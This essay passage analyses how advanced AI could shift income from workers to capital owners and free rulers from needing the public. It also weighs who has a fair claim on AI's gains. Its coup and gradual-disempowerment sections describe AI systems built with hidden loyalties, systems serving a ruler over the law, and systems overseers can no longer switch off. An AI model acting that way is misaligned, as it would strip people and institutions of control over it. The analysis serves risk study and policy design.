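One objection to the argument's second step is that a rising capital share may stop well short of 100%. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that investors build another machine only if it earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year because better models keep appearing, and savers want a 3% return, each new machine must earn 33% a year. Capital stops accumulating when returns fall below that level, and Albrecht thinks capital's share of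 income might settle at 70% or 80%.

This is a fair correction, but it makes little difference to inequality between workers and owners. In the example at the start of this section, the richest tenth receives 63% of national income if capital's share is 80%, and 70% if it is 100%.

Albrecht's point about obsolescence matters more if we look at the income owners can spend. Suppose capital earns 80 of every 100 units of output, but owners must use 40 of those to replace outdated machines. They are left with 40 and workers with 20, so capital's share after replacement costs is 67%.

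In Restrepo's model, labour keeps some value even if machines are perfect substitutes for people, because a worker who saves the economy some compute is still worth the price of that compute. This contradicts Albrecht's claim that perfect substitution would make labour worthless.

### Scarce human services

People might still prefer some services from other people. This could keep labour's share of income high even if machines could do everything, because human labour would stay scarce as machines multiplied. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas expects a growing share of spending to go to what he calls the relational sector, where human involvement is part of the product's value. He includes more than performers in this sector. If patients will pay extra for a doctor to deliver a diagnosis and offer support, the job can survive even if machines do everything else in it.

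Imas described some evidence for this in the interview with Patel. He and his colleagues asked people how much they would really pay for an art print. People valued a unique print much more if an artist had made it than if an AI had. When they heard there would be 500 copies, the price they would pay dropped sharply for the human-made print but not for the AI-made one. This suggests that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. The result doesn't show how much of their income very rich people would spend on such connections.

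Trammell accepts the logic. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines a consumer whose satisfaction from *K* units of machine-made goods and *L* units of human services is

10 × (1 − *e*<sup>−*K*</sup>) + (1 − *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>).

This consumer cares far more about machine-made goods, which can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction, than about human services, which can provide only 1. But if *L* stays at 1 while *K* grows, the share of spending that goes to human services rises from 9% when *K* is 1 to 52% when *K* is 5 and 99% when *K* is 10. By then, the consumer has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing.

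Trammell nevertheless expects human services only to slow the fall in labour's share. One reason is that other things, such as natural beaches, will also be scarce. Some goods also stay valuable because people use them to compete. For example, a country may keep wanting more weapons as long as its rival keeps buying them. Human services also take time to enjoy, so a concert with human musicians may lose its audience to better entertainment even if the tickets are free.

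His best argument is that machines will also produce new things to want. As people's incomes grew over the past thousand years, they spent the money on products that did not exist at the start. An economist in Mongolia back then might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything else on singers. Similarly, the original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to under a fifth today as companies invented alternatives, even though none was quite the same.

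The richest people may also be the least interested in services provided by humans. In the interview, Patel said that Mark Zuckerberg hires martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta, where it pays for data centres. People who never tire of accumulating capital save more, so over time they own more of the economy and their tastes have more influence. Imas replied that if returns fell, rich people would have less reason to invest and would spend more. His argument depends on whether they run out of profitable uses for machines.

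This is the strongest objection to Trammell and Patel because it depends on what people want rather than what machines can do, so it would still apply under full automation. The size of the effect is unknown. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of the American economy, and their wages less than 0.6%, though health care and teaching are much larger and also involve human contact. Even a high labour share would do little for most workers if the money went to a few stars.

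### Competition and cheap goods

Another objection is that owners of AI will not be able to keep the gains, because competition will force them to cut prices. This objection has good historical support. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that railway companies captured only a small part of the value they created, and that most of it went to people who bought and sold the goods the railways carried. The same could happen to AI companies if many of them sold similar models.

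The economist Garett Jones considers an extreme case in a comment quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026). He suggests that if machines can do everything people can, capital might become so abundant that it is free, like air, and its share of income would be zero. Marginal Revolution stresses that this is a thought experiment, not a prediction. The blogger Zvi points out in *Dos Capital* that if machines are perfect substitutes for people and cost nothing, human labour is worth nothing either. But investors would stop building machines long before they became free, for the reason Albrecht gives.

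Competition between AI companies can eliminate unusually high profits, but the owners of chips, power stations and land must still earn enough to keep supplying them. Competition therefore has much more effect on how income is divided among owners than on how it is divided between owners and workers. Lower prices help everyone who has some income, but if prices fall by 90% and a worker's wage falls by 99%, the worker can buy only a tenth as much as before. Under full automation, competition reduces the cost of supporting people who have no capital, but they still need someone to give them money.

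### Spent and divided fortunes

Great fortunes often disappear because heirs waste them, divide them among many children or give them away. Trammell and Patel agree that this limited dynasties in the past, but they expect families to get better at preventing it, for example through trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital. They add that anyone who did spend a fortune in an automated economy could never earn it back.

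Spending a fortune also does less to reduce inequality once machines do the work. An heir who buys yachts and gives parties today pays shipbuilders, cooks and musicians. In a fully automated economy, most of that money would go to the owners of the machines that built the yacht and cooked the food. The heir's family would fall in the wealth ranking, but wealth overall would be no more widely spread. Giving fortunes away or dividing them among many children does put capital into more hands. Whether this could keep pace depends on how fast the remaining fortunes grow, so this objection holds under full automation only if owners are much more generous than they have been so far.

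Zvi thinks the whole debate overlooks a larger problem. Trammell and Patel assume that people will keep owning the capital, but that assumption would be wrong if AIs came to own most of it or stopped respecting human property, the dangers discussed earlier. Neither possibility supports the economists who expect workers to keep a large share of income.

### Wages, jobs and the labour share so far

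In the United States, labour's share of income in private business outside farming stayed within a few points of 63% from the late 1940s until about 2000, and has fallen since. Trammell and Patel report that capital's share has recently been as high as 44%, which leaves 56% for labour. These figures come from national accounts, so they cover the whole sector but cannot show what caused the change. The decline began two decades before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain it.

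Even the size of the decline is uncertain. Statisticians have to guess how much of a self-employed plumber's income is a wage and how much is a return on the van and tools. They have also started counting spending on software and research as investment, which increases measured income from capital. In the interview with Patel, Imas cited work that finds no decline when the accounting rules are kept constant.

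The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, America's largest payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do, and compared changes in employment within the same firm after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. In an August 2026 update, the researchers put employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

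Because the comparison is within firms, it rules out the possibility that exposed workers happened to work for struggling companies, but it can't rule out every other cause. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, which may have hurt young programmers more than other young employees. We also can't infer from a relative decline how many jobs disappeared, since some of the gap may reflect growth in other occupations.

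In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. They compared workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots with those that did not, before and after ChatGPT's release. Many workers used chatbots, but average pay and hours barely changed. The official records make this unusually reliable evidence about people who already had jobs. The study is less informative about graduates companies never hired, and it covers only the technology's first years.

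Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab use a government household survey to track how quickly the mix of occupations is changing across the American economy, and compare this with earlier periods when computers and the internet were spreading. Imas said of their latest report that "you really have to squint to see anything happening". The Yale method would detect mass displacement, but it could easily miss a problem confined to one age group, so the Yale and Stanford findings are compatible. If young people in the most exposed jobs were 1% of the workforce and a fifth of those jobs vanished, total employment would fall by only 0.2%.

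Ruan's survey includes other studies with conflicting results. One found that before chatbots arrived, European occupations more exposed to AI gained jobs, especially highly skilled ones, while another found that AI adoption reduced employment in local American labour markets.

Slow displacement can do harm without causing mass unemployment. Imas gives the example of American telephone operators, whom automatic exchanges gradually replaced between 1920 and 1940. Most found other work, but often at lower pay. He worries that governments would respond quickly to a sudden jump in unemployment but might do little about a long decline like this.

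These studies cannot test what would happen under full automation, because today's AI still depends on people. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can keep rising until shortly before they collapse, so good employment figures in 2026 are weak evidence of how workers would fare under full automation. A shortage of entry-level jobs also does not mean that labour's share of income is about to vanish.

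The price of computing may be a more useful sign. For decades, computing became cheaper so quickly that spending on it shrank as a share of the economy, even as the quantity grew enormously. Patel notes that an H100, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although better chips are available and there is far more compute. If rents stayed high while the supply of chips multiplied, capital's share would rise, as it does when σ is above 1. So far, the higher rent may only mean that chip makers have not caught up with demand.

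## How control of AI could free rulers from dependence on the public

When nobody needs people's labour, they lose bargaining power as well as wages. A government that taxes wages and recruits soldiers has reason to keep millions of people healthy, educated and fairly content, because it loses money and security if they strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. If machines supplied most of its revenue and guarded its buildings, it would lose much less by ignoring those people. Taxes and benefits could in principle make up for workers' falling share of income, but only if whoever controls the machines has a reason to pay.

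### Why rulers share

The tendency of rulers to reward people they need is clearest in wartime. The top rate of American income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, in *Taxing the Rich* (2016), found that countries that fought the First World War with mass armies raised taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not. They think fairness was the main reason, since a government that conscripted poor men could hardly refuse demands to tax the rich more heavily. But mass armies are also expensive, so it is difficult to separate the effect of fairness from the need for revenue.

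Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the spread of the vote in a similar way. When the poor threatened revolution, a promise of benefits was not enough, because the rich could break it once the danger had passed. The vote gave the poor a lasting way to hold the rich to their promise.

The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, with two colleagues, developed a more general theory that rulers serve the people whose support they need to stay in office. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) calls these people the winning coalition. Its members come from a larger group, the selectorate, which includes everyone with some chance of joining. When England needed a new king in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq every adult could vote, but Saddam depended on the Republican Guard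 and his own clan.

Suppose a country has 1,000 citizens, all in the selectorate, and its ruler has 1,000 units to spend each year. The ruler can either buy clean water, worth 10 units to every citizen, or divide the money equally among essential supporters. If there are 10 supporters, each would get 100 units, so they prefer the money. If there are 500, each would get only 2, so they prefer the water, which also benefits the other 500 citizens. With 100 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them.

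A small coalition also lets the ruler keep more. A challenger could offer the 10 supporters 100 units each this year, but he could replace them once in power. A defector therefore has only a 1% chance of a lasting place. If supporters value next year's reward at 80% of this year's, about 20 units a year keeps each of them loyal, so the ruler spends 200 and keeps 800. With 500 supporters, a defector has a 50% chance of a lasting place, and the cheapest way to beat the challenger is to provide the water, which uses up the whole budget.

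A ruler's incentive to provide public goods also depends on where revenue comes from. If clean water makes workers productive enough to raise later tax revenue by 1,200, even a ruler with 10 supporters should buy it. That return disappears if the revenue comes from machines. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) uses the term "free resources" for income that governments can collect without a productive population, such as oil revenue and foreign aid. Free speech and free assembly make an economy more productive but also help rebels organise. A threatened ruler who relies on workers' taxes therefore loses revenue by suppressing these freedoms, while one who relies on oil loses much less.

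Other political scientists dispute the theory's evidence or its logic. When Clarke and Stone (2008) re-estimated its main statistical results in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, using a method they considered correct, the most important ones disappeared. They attribute the apparent effect of coalition size partly to its correlation with democracy. In a reply, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors accepted the criticism of their method but maintained that coalition size predicts the provision of public goods. Arena and Nicoletti object to the theory's logic, showing that leaders with large coalitions may prefer club goods, which benefit only a particular group.

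A test within one country avoids some of these problems. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that districts with smaller winning coalitions received more maize vouchers and road construction, while districts with larger ones had better access to health care and electricity. This fits the theory only if roads count as a private benefit, though most economists would call them a public good. The general idea that rulers look after the people they need is better supported than any claim about the precise effect of coalition size.

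### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this idea to AI in an essay series, *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse government. States and companies now invest in people because they need skilled workers, taxpayers and customers. Drago and Laine argue that if AI takes over the work, powerful actors will get more from investing in data centres and energy than in schools, and ordinary people will lose the means to remove those in power.

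Drago and Laine support their argument with earlier changes in technology. Bronze was effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate a battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm many infantry, and power then spread more widely. Industrial states later needed educated workers and free scientists, so they benefited from becoming more liberal. Drago and Laine think competition between states drives this process. A government that kept spending on people it no longer needed might fall behind a rival that spent the money on machines.

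These examples cover thousands of years and leave out much, including religion and the many industrial dictatorships. Drago and Laine say an incentive does not guarantee an outcome, since cultures and institutions also have strong effects. Oil states offer a better test, because there are dozens of them and their revenue has risen and fallen within living memory.

### Oil states and Norway

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that when governments faced revolutionary pressure, those with oil revenue or similar income tended to cut public goods and became more likely to turn authoritarian, while those without it tended to provide more public goods and democratise. This is close to the situation Drago and Laine fear, because it concerns how rulers respond when people demand more from them.

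But many oil states were autocracies before anyone found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods, some back to 1800, and found no general tendency for greater reliance on oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross (2014) replied that foreign companies took much of the profit until governments seized control of the industry in the 1970s, and that oil has hindered democracy since then. If they are right, AI profits would corrupt a government only once it could collect them. Profits that stayed with the companies could still buy political influence, but oil states provide less evidence about that.

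Rulers of oil states often share generously when they fear unrest. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Kuwaiti citizens receive free health care and pay no income tax, but these benefits did not secure them political power. In May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution.

Kuwait also shows that being needed does not always give people bargaining power. About two-thirds of its residents are foreigners. The country depends on their work, yet they cannot vote and receive few of the benefits that citizens do. An employer can easily replace any one of them, and the state can deport those who protest. Workers need a way to act together and a legal right to stay before their usefulness gives them much influence.

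Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. It had parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all men and women from 1913, long before oil companies found its first large field in 1969. It taxed the oil heavily, saved much of the revenue in a public fund and remained one of the world's most stable democracies. Venezuela began large-scale oil production decades before it had a lasting democracy. It kept elected governments from 1958 but slid into authoritarian rule after 1999.

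Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall. It is weaker evidence about full automation, because the Norwegian state still needed its people's work. Even today the oil fund pays for only about a quarter of the government's budget, and most of the rest comes from taxing an economy that depends on human workers. Norwegians also staff the hospitals and the army. No country has yet reached the point where its citizens' work is unnecessary, so there is no example of a democracy surviving that change.

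### A lead that rivals cannot close

Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean a lead large enough to let one actor dominate the world. An actor with such a lead would not need to bargain with other states or its own public.

The arithmetic in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how a small head start could become so large. If two economies both double every year and one is a year ahead, it is always twice as large. But growth might itself keep accelerating. Suppose each economy's size after *t* years is *e*<sup>*t*²</sup>, and one of them starts a year earlier. The leader is then larger by a factor of

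*e*<sup>(*t*+1)² − *t*²</sup> = *e*<sup>2*t*+1</sup>,

which is about 20 when *t* is 1 and nearly 150 when *t* is 2. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a leader could make a temporary advantage permanent by claiming scarce minerals, by building on the high seas or in space, or by shaping regulation to suit itself.

The result holds only if growth keeps accelerating and the follower cannot copy the leader or steal its designs. Drago and Laine expect several powers to stay in contention, because robots and factories take time to build even when software improves quickly. A larger economy also does not guarantee military control. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power and had by far the largest economy, yet it did not stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe and building a bomb. But the United States had few bombs at first, and a superintelligent military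 might give its owner a much greater advantage.

### Soldiers who never refuse

A government can also free itself from dependence on its own people without being far ahead of other countries. Even dictators have needed thousands of soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet leaders tried to take power in Moscow, but their forces did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Surveillance also took many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, roughly one for every 180.

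Machines could do much of this work and might never disobey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, describes three dangers. The head of a government or company could insist on AI systems that are loyal to him or her instead of to the law. Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve the public. And a small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself, leaving everyone else unable to detect or resist a seizure of power. A coup could therefore come from an elected leader or from inside a company, as well as from generals.

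In the earlier example, automation would reduce the number of supporters a ruler needs from 500 to 10, or perhaps to one. At first, the technicians who maintain the machines would be essential supporters and could demand a lot in return. They would lose this position if the machines could maintain one another.

Automation could also protect democracy. A human soldier may obey an illegal order out of fear, but engineers could design a military system to reject any order that lacked proper legal authority. This protection would depend largely on who writes the system's instructions and who can change them later.

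### Losing influence without a coup

People might lose power even if nobody tried to take it from them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions have served people partly because they depended on people to operate. Companies needed workers and customers, states needed taxpayers and officials, and culture needed people to create and spread it. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions could gradually stop serving people's interests through decisions that each seem reasonable at the time.

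A tax office, for example, might first use AI to check returns, then to decide appeals, and later to draft the rules. Each step saves money and reduces errors. After ten years the minister is still formally in charge, but no official understands the whole system well enough to overrule it, and switching it off would halt the state's income. The companies that supply the systems pay much of the country's tax and can afford to influence voters and legislators.

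Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure what they need to live. Redistribution alone may not prevent the first from leading to the second. If people live on public payments instead of wages, they depend more on the state while the state depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil income and have little need to answer to taxpayers.

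Unlike a coup, this process might leave no person in control. That makes it harder to notice, but it also leaves more time to correct mistakes. An elected government that saw the problem after ten years could still order the tax office to retrain its staff, if voters and courts still had real authority.

### What could still restrain the powerful

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing only the feedback that makes matters worse, when people also react to what they think is coming and organise. He thinks open conflict over AI is likely well before anyone has lost all influence. He points out that AI threatens highly skilled workers, who may find it easier to organise than earlier victims of automation. American screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a rule that studios cannot force them to use AI.

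The writers succeeded because the studios still needed scripts. English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812 had less success. The government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and Jedlička describes the direct effect of their revolts as often short-lived. Both cases suggest that resistance works best early, while people can still withhold something valuable.

Elections can protect people whose labour nobody needs. American pensioners cannot threaten to stop working, yet Social Security, which mostly pays retirement pensions, takes about a fifth of the federal budget. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger workers expect to need the same pension later. This is a serious objection to any theory that only economic usefulness protects people. But these votes are cast in a country where the armed forces and the administration accept election results, and machines loyal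 to a ruler could change that.

Several strong AI developers might also check one another. A company that tried to take over would face rivals with similar systems and a reason to expose it. This would help prevent any one developer from gaining a decisive advantage, but the public may gain little from a balance among the powerful. When English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta in 1215, many of its terms protected the barons' property, and peasants tied to a lord's land gained very little. Competition between states could even make matters worse if governments felt forced to cut spending on their people to keep up.

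Owners may still need legitimacy, because people who accept their authority are easier to govern, though public consent matters less as coercion becomes easier. Their staff can also resist them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on AI for military drones, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, a promise it dropped in 2025. Employees have this influence only while a company needs them.

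Countries may also follow different paths. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and welfare systems to absorb job losses better than American institutions, and expects China's Communist Party to control AI deployment more tightly. Such differences would count against the prediction of a single worldwide decline, but in China, tighter control of AI could also mean tighter control of the public.

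Some observations would help decide between these views. The intelligence curse would look more likely if governments with growing revenue from AI companies cut schools and health care in regions where jobs had disappeared, or if they weakened courts and the press without losing investment. It would look less likely if unemployed voters kept winning benefits that AI companies opposed. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy runs without people, and whether people can still understand the laws they live under. A good test of gradual disempowerment is whether a government or company can remove an AI system from an important role after deciding to do so. For automated security forces, the number of people whose refusal could stop an unlawful order is more informative than the number of drones.

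### Spreading AI, strengthening institutions and limiting command

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine propose spreading AI capability as widely as possible. They call for tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and for models that small businesses can adapt with their own knowledge. This would keep people useful for longer and give them time to acquire a share of the AI economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly want data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries.

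The time available may be shorter than Drago and Laine assumed. They used a trend from the research group METR with a doubling time of about seven months, which put AI almost seven years away from completing month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* put the doubling time at 4.2 months, which would reduce the seven years to about four. Access to a model also gives people little bargaining power if someone else owns nearly all the computers, because a shopkeeper with one excellent AI assistant cannot compete with a company that runs a million of them.

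Wide access also makes misuse easier, so Drago and Laine want heavy investment in defences against engineered diseases and cyberattacks. They oppose concentrating AI in a single national or international project, because its leaders might never give up their power. They cite the Soviet Union, where a supposedly temporary dictatorship gave Stalin control of the state. This is a strong objection to a project run by one government, but it applies less to a joint project like the one modelled on Intelsat, if members hold real vetoes and the computers are in several countries.

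Stronger democratic institutions address the problem more directly. Legislatures could hire their own AI experts, courts could demand reasons for automated decisions, and citizens could use AI advisers to follow what their governments do. Kulveit and colleagues would also restrict AI's role in some important decisions and tax AI revenue to support human participation. They recognise that a country or company that adopted costly limits alone would lose ground to its competitors, so many of these measures need international agreement.

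Limits on who may command AI systems are narrower, and a government could adopt them sooner. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that systems refuse to help with coups, that independent experts check them for hidden loyalties, and that no single person control the most powerful ones. If an unlawful order needs approval from three officials, and each independently has a 10% chance of agreeing, the chance that all three agree is 0.1%. That chance could be close to 100% if one leader appoints all three for their loyalty.

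These limits would protect the elections and courts through which people could demand an income, but they would not provide one. They would also do little about gradual disempowerment, in which nobody gives an unlawful order. They are much easier to introduce while armies still consist mainly of people, because a ruler who already commands a loyal automated force has no reason to accept them.

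## Who has a fair claim on the gains, at home and abroad

People could use elections and courts to demand a share of the gains from AI, but they would still have to settle who deserves what. Someone may have a claim because others put her at risk, because she helped make AI possible, because she is in need, or because she owns an AI company. These grounds support claims by different people and for very different sums.

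### Compensation for risk

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. If superintelligence goes badly, she could die along with everyone else, so they think fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits if it goes well. The argument has four premises:

1. Building superintelligence exposes everyone alive to some chance of disaster.
2. Most of these people have not agreed to the risk and cannot avoid it.
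3. Anyone who puts others at risk for their own ends owes them compensation.
4. Nobody can compensate the victims of a disaster that kills them.

The compensation must therefore come from the gains made if no disaster happens. This is the reason for universal benefit, which covers everyone alive at the transition and anyone else the transition could harm.

The share could be large. American regulators value a saved life at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that rate, a 1% risk of death is worth $130,000. Paying that to all 8.2 billion people would cost more than $1,000 trillion, or about nine years of world output. Nobody could pay it today, but an economy fifty times as large would produce that much in about ten weeks. Poor people accept less money for dangerous work, so if the payment followed local wages, the girl would get far less than an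 American for the same risk.

Deciding who should pay is harder. Several companies and governments create the danger by racing each other, and those that lose the race may have no gains to share. A levy on every developer, proportional to the computing power it uses, would collect some of the money before anyone knew who had won.

Developers might reply that they will compensate the girl in kind. Suppose new medicines cut her chance of dying young from 3% to 1%, while AI adds a risk of 1%. She is safer on balance, but only if the medicines reach her village, which universal benefit is meant to ensure. A more serious objection is that some people would refuse such a gamble whatever they were offered, and compensating them afterwards does not make it right to have gambled with their lives. We can conclude from the argument what developers owe if they go ahead, but not that they may go ahead.

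Bostrom and colleagues warn that a developer may drop a worthwhile project if it has to pay for the harm to others but collects nothing for the benefit to them. Suppose a project would bring its developer $10, bring other people $100 and cause them $20 of expected harm. The project would leave the world $90 better off, but the developer would lose $10 and so will drop it.

People can also suffer from a system that works exactly as its owner intended. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if it also takes account of everyone it affects. Their example is a social network whose software successfully keeps users engaged but makes politics more polarised. Still, being harmed does not always entitle someone to compensation. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery usually cannot demand it.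 A worker who loses her job to a machine is in much the same position, so her claim to a share of the gains has to rest on contribution or need.

### Contribution to what AI learned

US Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest American AI companies, and he bases his case on what people contributed to AI. According to Financial Express, he wrote that because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity." Companies trained their models on books, articles, artwork and computer code by millions of people, mostly without asking or paying them. If those who contribute to a joint product deserve part of its value, these people have a claim to some of the gains from AI.

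In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) extend the argument to what they call the global tree of knowledge. AI depends on logic and mathematics that people developed over centuries, and also on today's teachers, miners and taxpayers. They think whoever draws on this shared knowledge and work should give something back.

The philosopher Robert Nozick rejected a similar argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Suppose your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street, one day each. Nozick argued that even if you enjoyed listening from your window, they could not force you to take a turn, since you never asked for the entertainment. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that AI companies, unlike the listener, deliberately gathered the material on an industrial scale and sell what they made from it. Their answer seems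 right, and it matters most for a plan like Sanders's, which would force companies to pay.

The argument doesn't determine how much each person should get. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and sets aside $50 billion for the people who wrote them. A novelist whose book runs to 130,000 tokens would receive about $430 if the company paid by volume. She would receive almost nothing if it paid by how much her book improved the model, because the model would work almost as well without it. If the company divided the money equally among everyone on Earth, she would get about $6.

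The law has so far done little to support the claim. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, but the settlement was over pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that the training itself was lawful.

Many people contributed nothing that a company could have used. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention fishers, young children and the inhabitants of remote islands, but argue that nobody can separate the contributions, so the practical course is to pay everyone. This argument is weak because we can be fairly sure that a baby has contributed nothing. An appeal to inheritance is stronger. No living person invented writing or arithmetic, so no living person has a better claim to them than a baby does. This argument supports an equal share for everyone, but only of the part of AI's value that comes from the past.

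Either version of the claim extends to people in other countries. Sanders's premise is about humanity, but he would pay only Americans. A Kenyan scientist whose papers helped train a model would get nothing, while an American who had never written anything would get a full share.

### Need

Some claims on the gains rest on need, regardless of how AI was built. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh start from the idea that everyone has a right to the essentials of a decent life, such as food, health care and schooling. If advanced technology is necessary to provide these essentials, or is the best practical way to provide them, people who lack them have a claim to benefit from it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) already includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits.

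About one person in ten lives on less than the equivalent of $3 a day, and these people have the strongest claim. Their claim ends once they have what they need.

Governments have the first duty to help their own citizens. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when governments fail, the duty passes to whoever is most able to help, which might mean richer countries or the companies that control the technology. One objection is that this applies equally to anyone rich, such as the heir to an oil fortune. Need explains why the rich should help the poor, but it gives AI companies a special responsibility only if they are much richer than anyone else or have something that money cannot easily replace, and both could be true of a company with superintelligence.

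Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also offer two arguments without an upper limit. One is that people who can do enormous good while giving up little ought to do it. The other is that it is unfair for so much to depend on where a person is born. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a rich country. Many people who agree that this is unfair still deny that they have a duty to correct something they did not cause.

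### What founders and investors can keep

Nozick gave the best-known defence of letting owners keep what they earn. He held that a person is entitled to something if they acquired it without wronging anyone, or got it by free exchange from someone who was entitled to it. In his example, a million basketball fans each pay 25 cents extra to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up $250,000 richer. Nozick argued that if the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, no one can complain about the result. Founders and investors can say the same about customers who choose to pay for AI. On this view, their share is whatever others freely agree to give them, and taxing it for redistribution violates their rights.

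The defence depends on how the companies acquired what they sell. If they wronged writers by using their work, Nozick's own theory requires them to put that right. He also wrote at length about compensating people for risk, so someone who accepts his view of property has good reason to accept the Azerbaijani girl's claim. An argument from risk is therefore the most likely to persuade people who dislike redistribution.

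Nozick also limited ownership. He argued that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever they like for it, because this would leave others worse off than if nobody owned it. He thought inventors were different, since their inventions would not exist without them. But he would not have let a patent bind someone who made the same invention independently, or last much longer than others would have needed to make it. Leading AI companies often match each other's models within months. By Nozick's reasoning, the winner could not fairly use its lead to shut rivals out of the market permanently, although it could keep the profits it made before they caught up.

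Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe a case that tests Nozick's theory. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than a century to protect their business. The theory implies that they wronged nobody, since patients were no worse off than if the family had invented nothing. Most people would find that hard to accept. In 1959, by contrast, Volvo let other manufacturers use its three-point seat belt for free.

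Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that inventors may deserve more than other people but not an exclusive right to the benefits. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that, in practice, American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers. Those consumers, however, had wages to spend on the resulting products.

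### Equality, the worst off, or enough for everyone

Even people who agree that everyone has a claim may disagree about how to divide the gains. Suppose a country with superintelligence can choose between three policies, which lead to these yearly incomes:

| | Poorest tenth | Typical household | Owners of AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal split | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| High tax | $60,000 | $90,000 | $600,000 |
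| Low tax | $45,000 | $120,000 | $9,000,000 |

Someone who cares only about equality must choose the equal split, even though it leaves everyone poorer. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Most egalitarians answer that equality is one value among several, so they can choose the high tax without giving up their view.

Rawls's difference principle allows inequality only when it benefits the worst-off group. It also selects the high tax, because the poorest tenth get $60,000 instead of $45,000 or $30,000. Under this principle, the typical household's $30,000 loss relative to the low tax does not count against the policy.

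The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is whether each person has enough, not whether some have more than others. He imagined ten people who each need five units of some resource to survive, with only forty units available. An equal division gives each person four, so everyone dies, while an unequal one can save eight. By "enough" he meant more than survival. In his view, a person has enough money when it is reasonable for them to be content without more. If $40,000 is enough, Frankfurt's view rules out the equal split but gives no reason to prefer the high tax to the low one.

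Rawls's difference principle permits a surgeon to earn more than a porter if the higher pay attracts people to surgery and porters are better off as a result. Once superintelligent machines perform the operations, extra income for their owners helps porters only if it pays for more or better machines. The principle would then permit much less inequality than it does today, although investors who expected this might not fund the machines.

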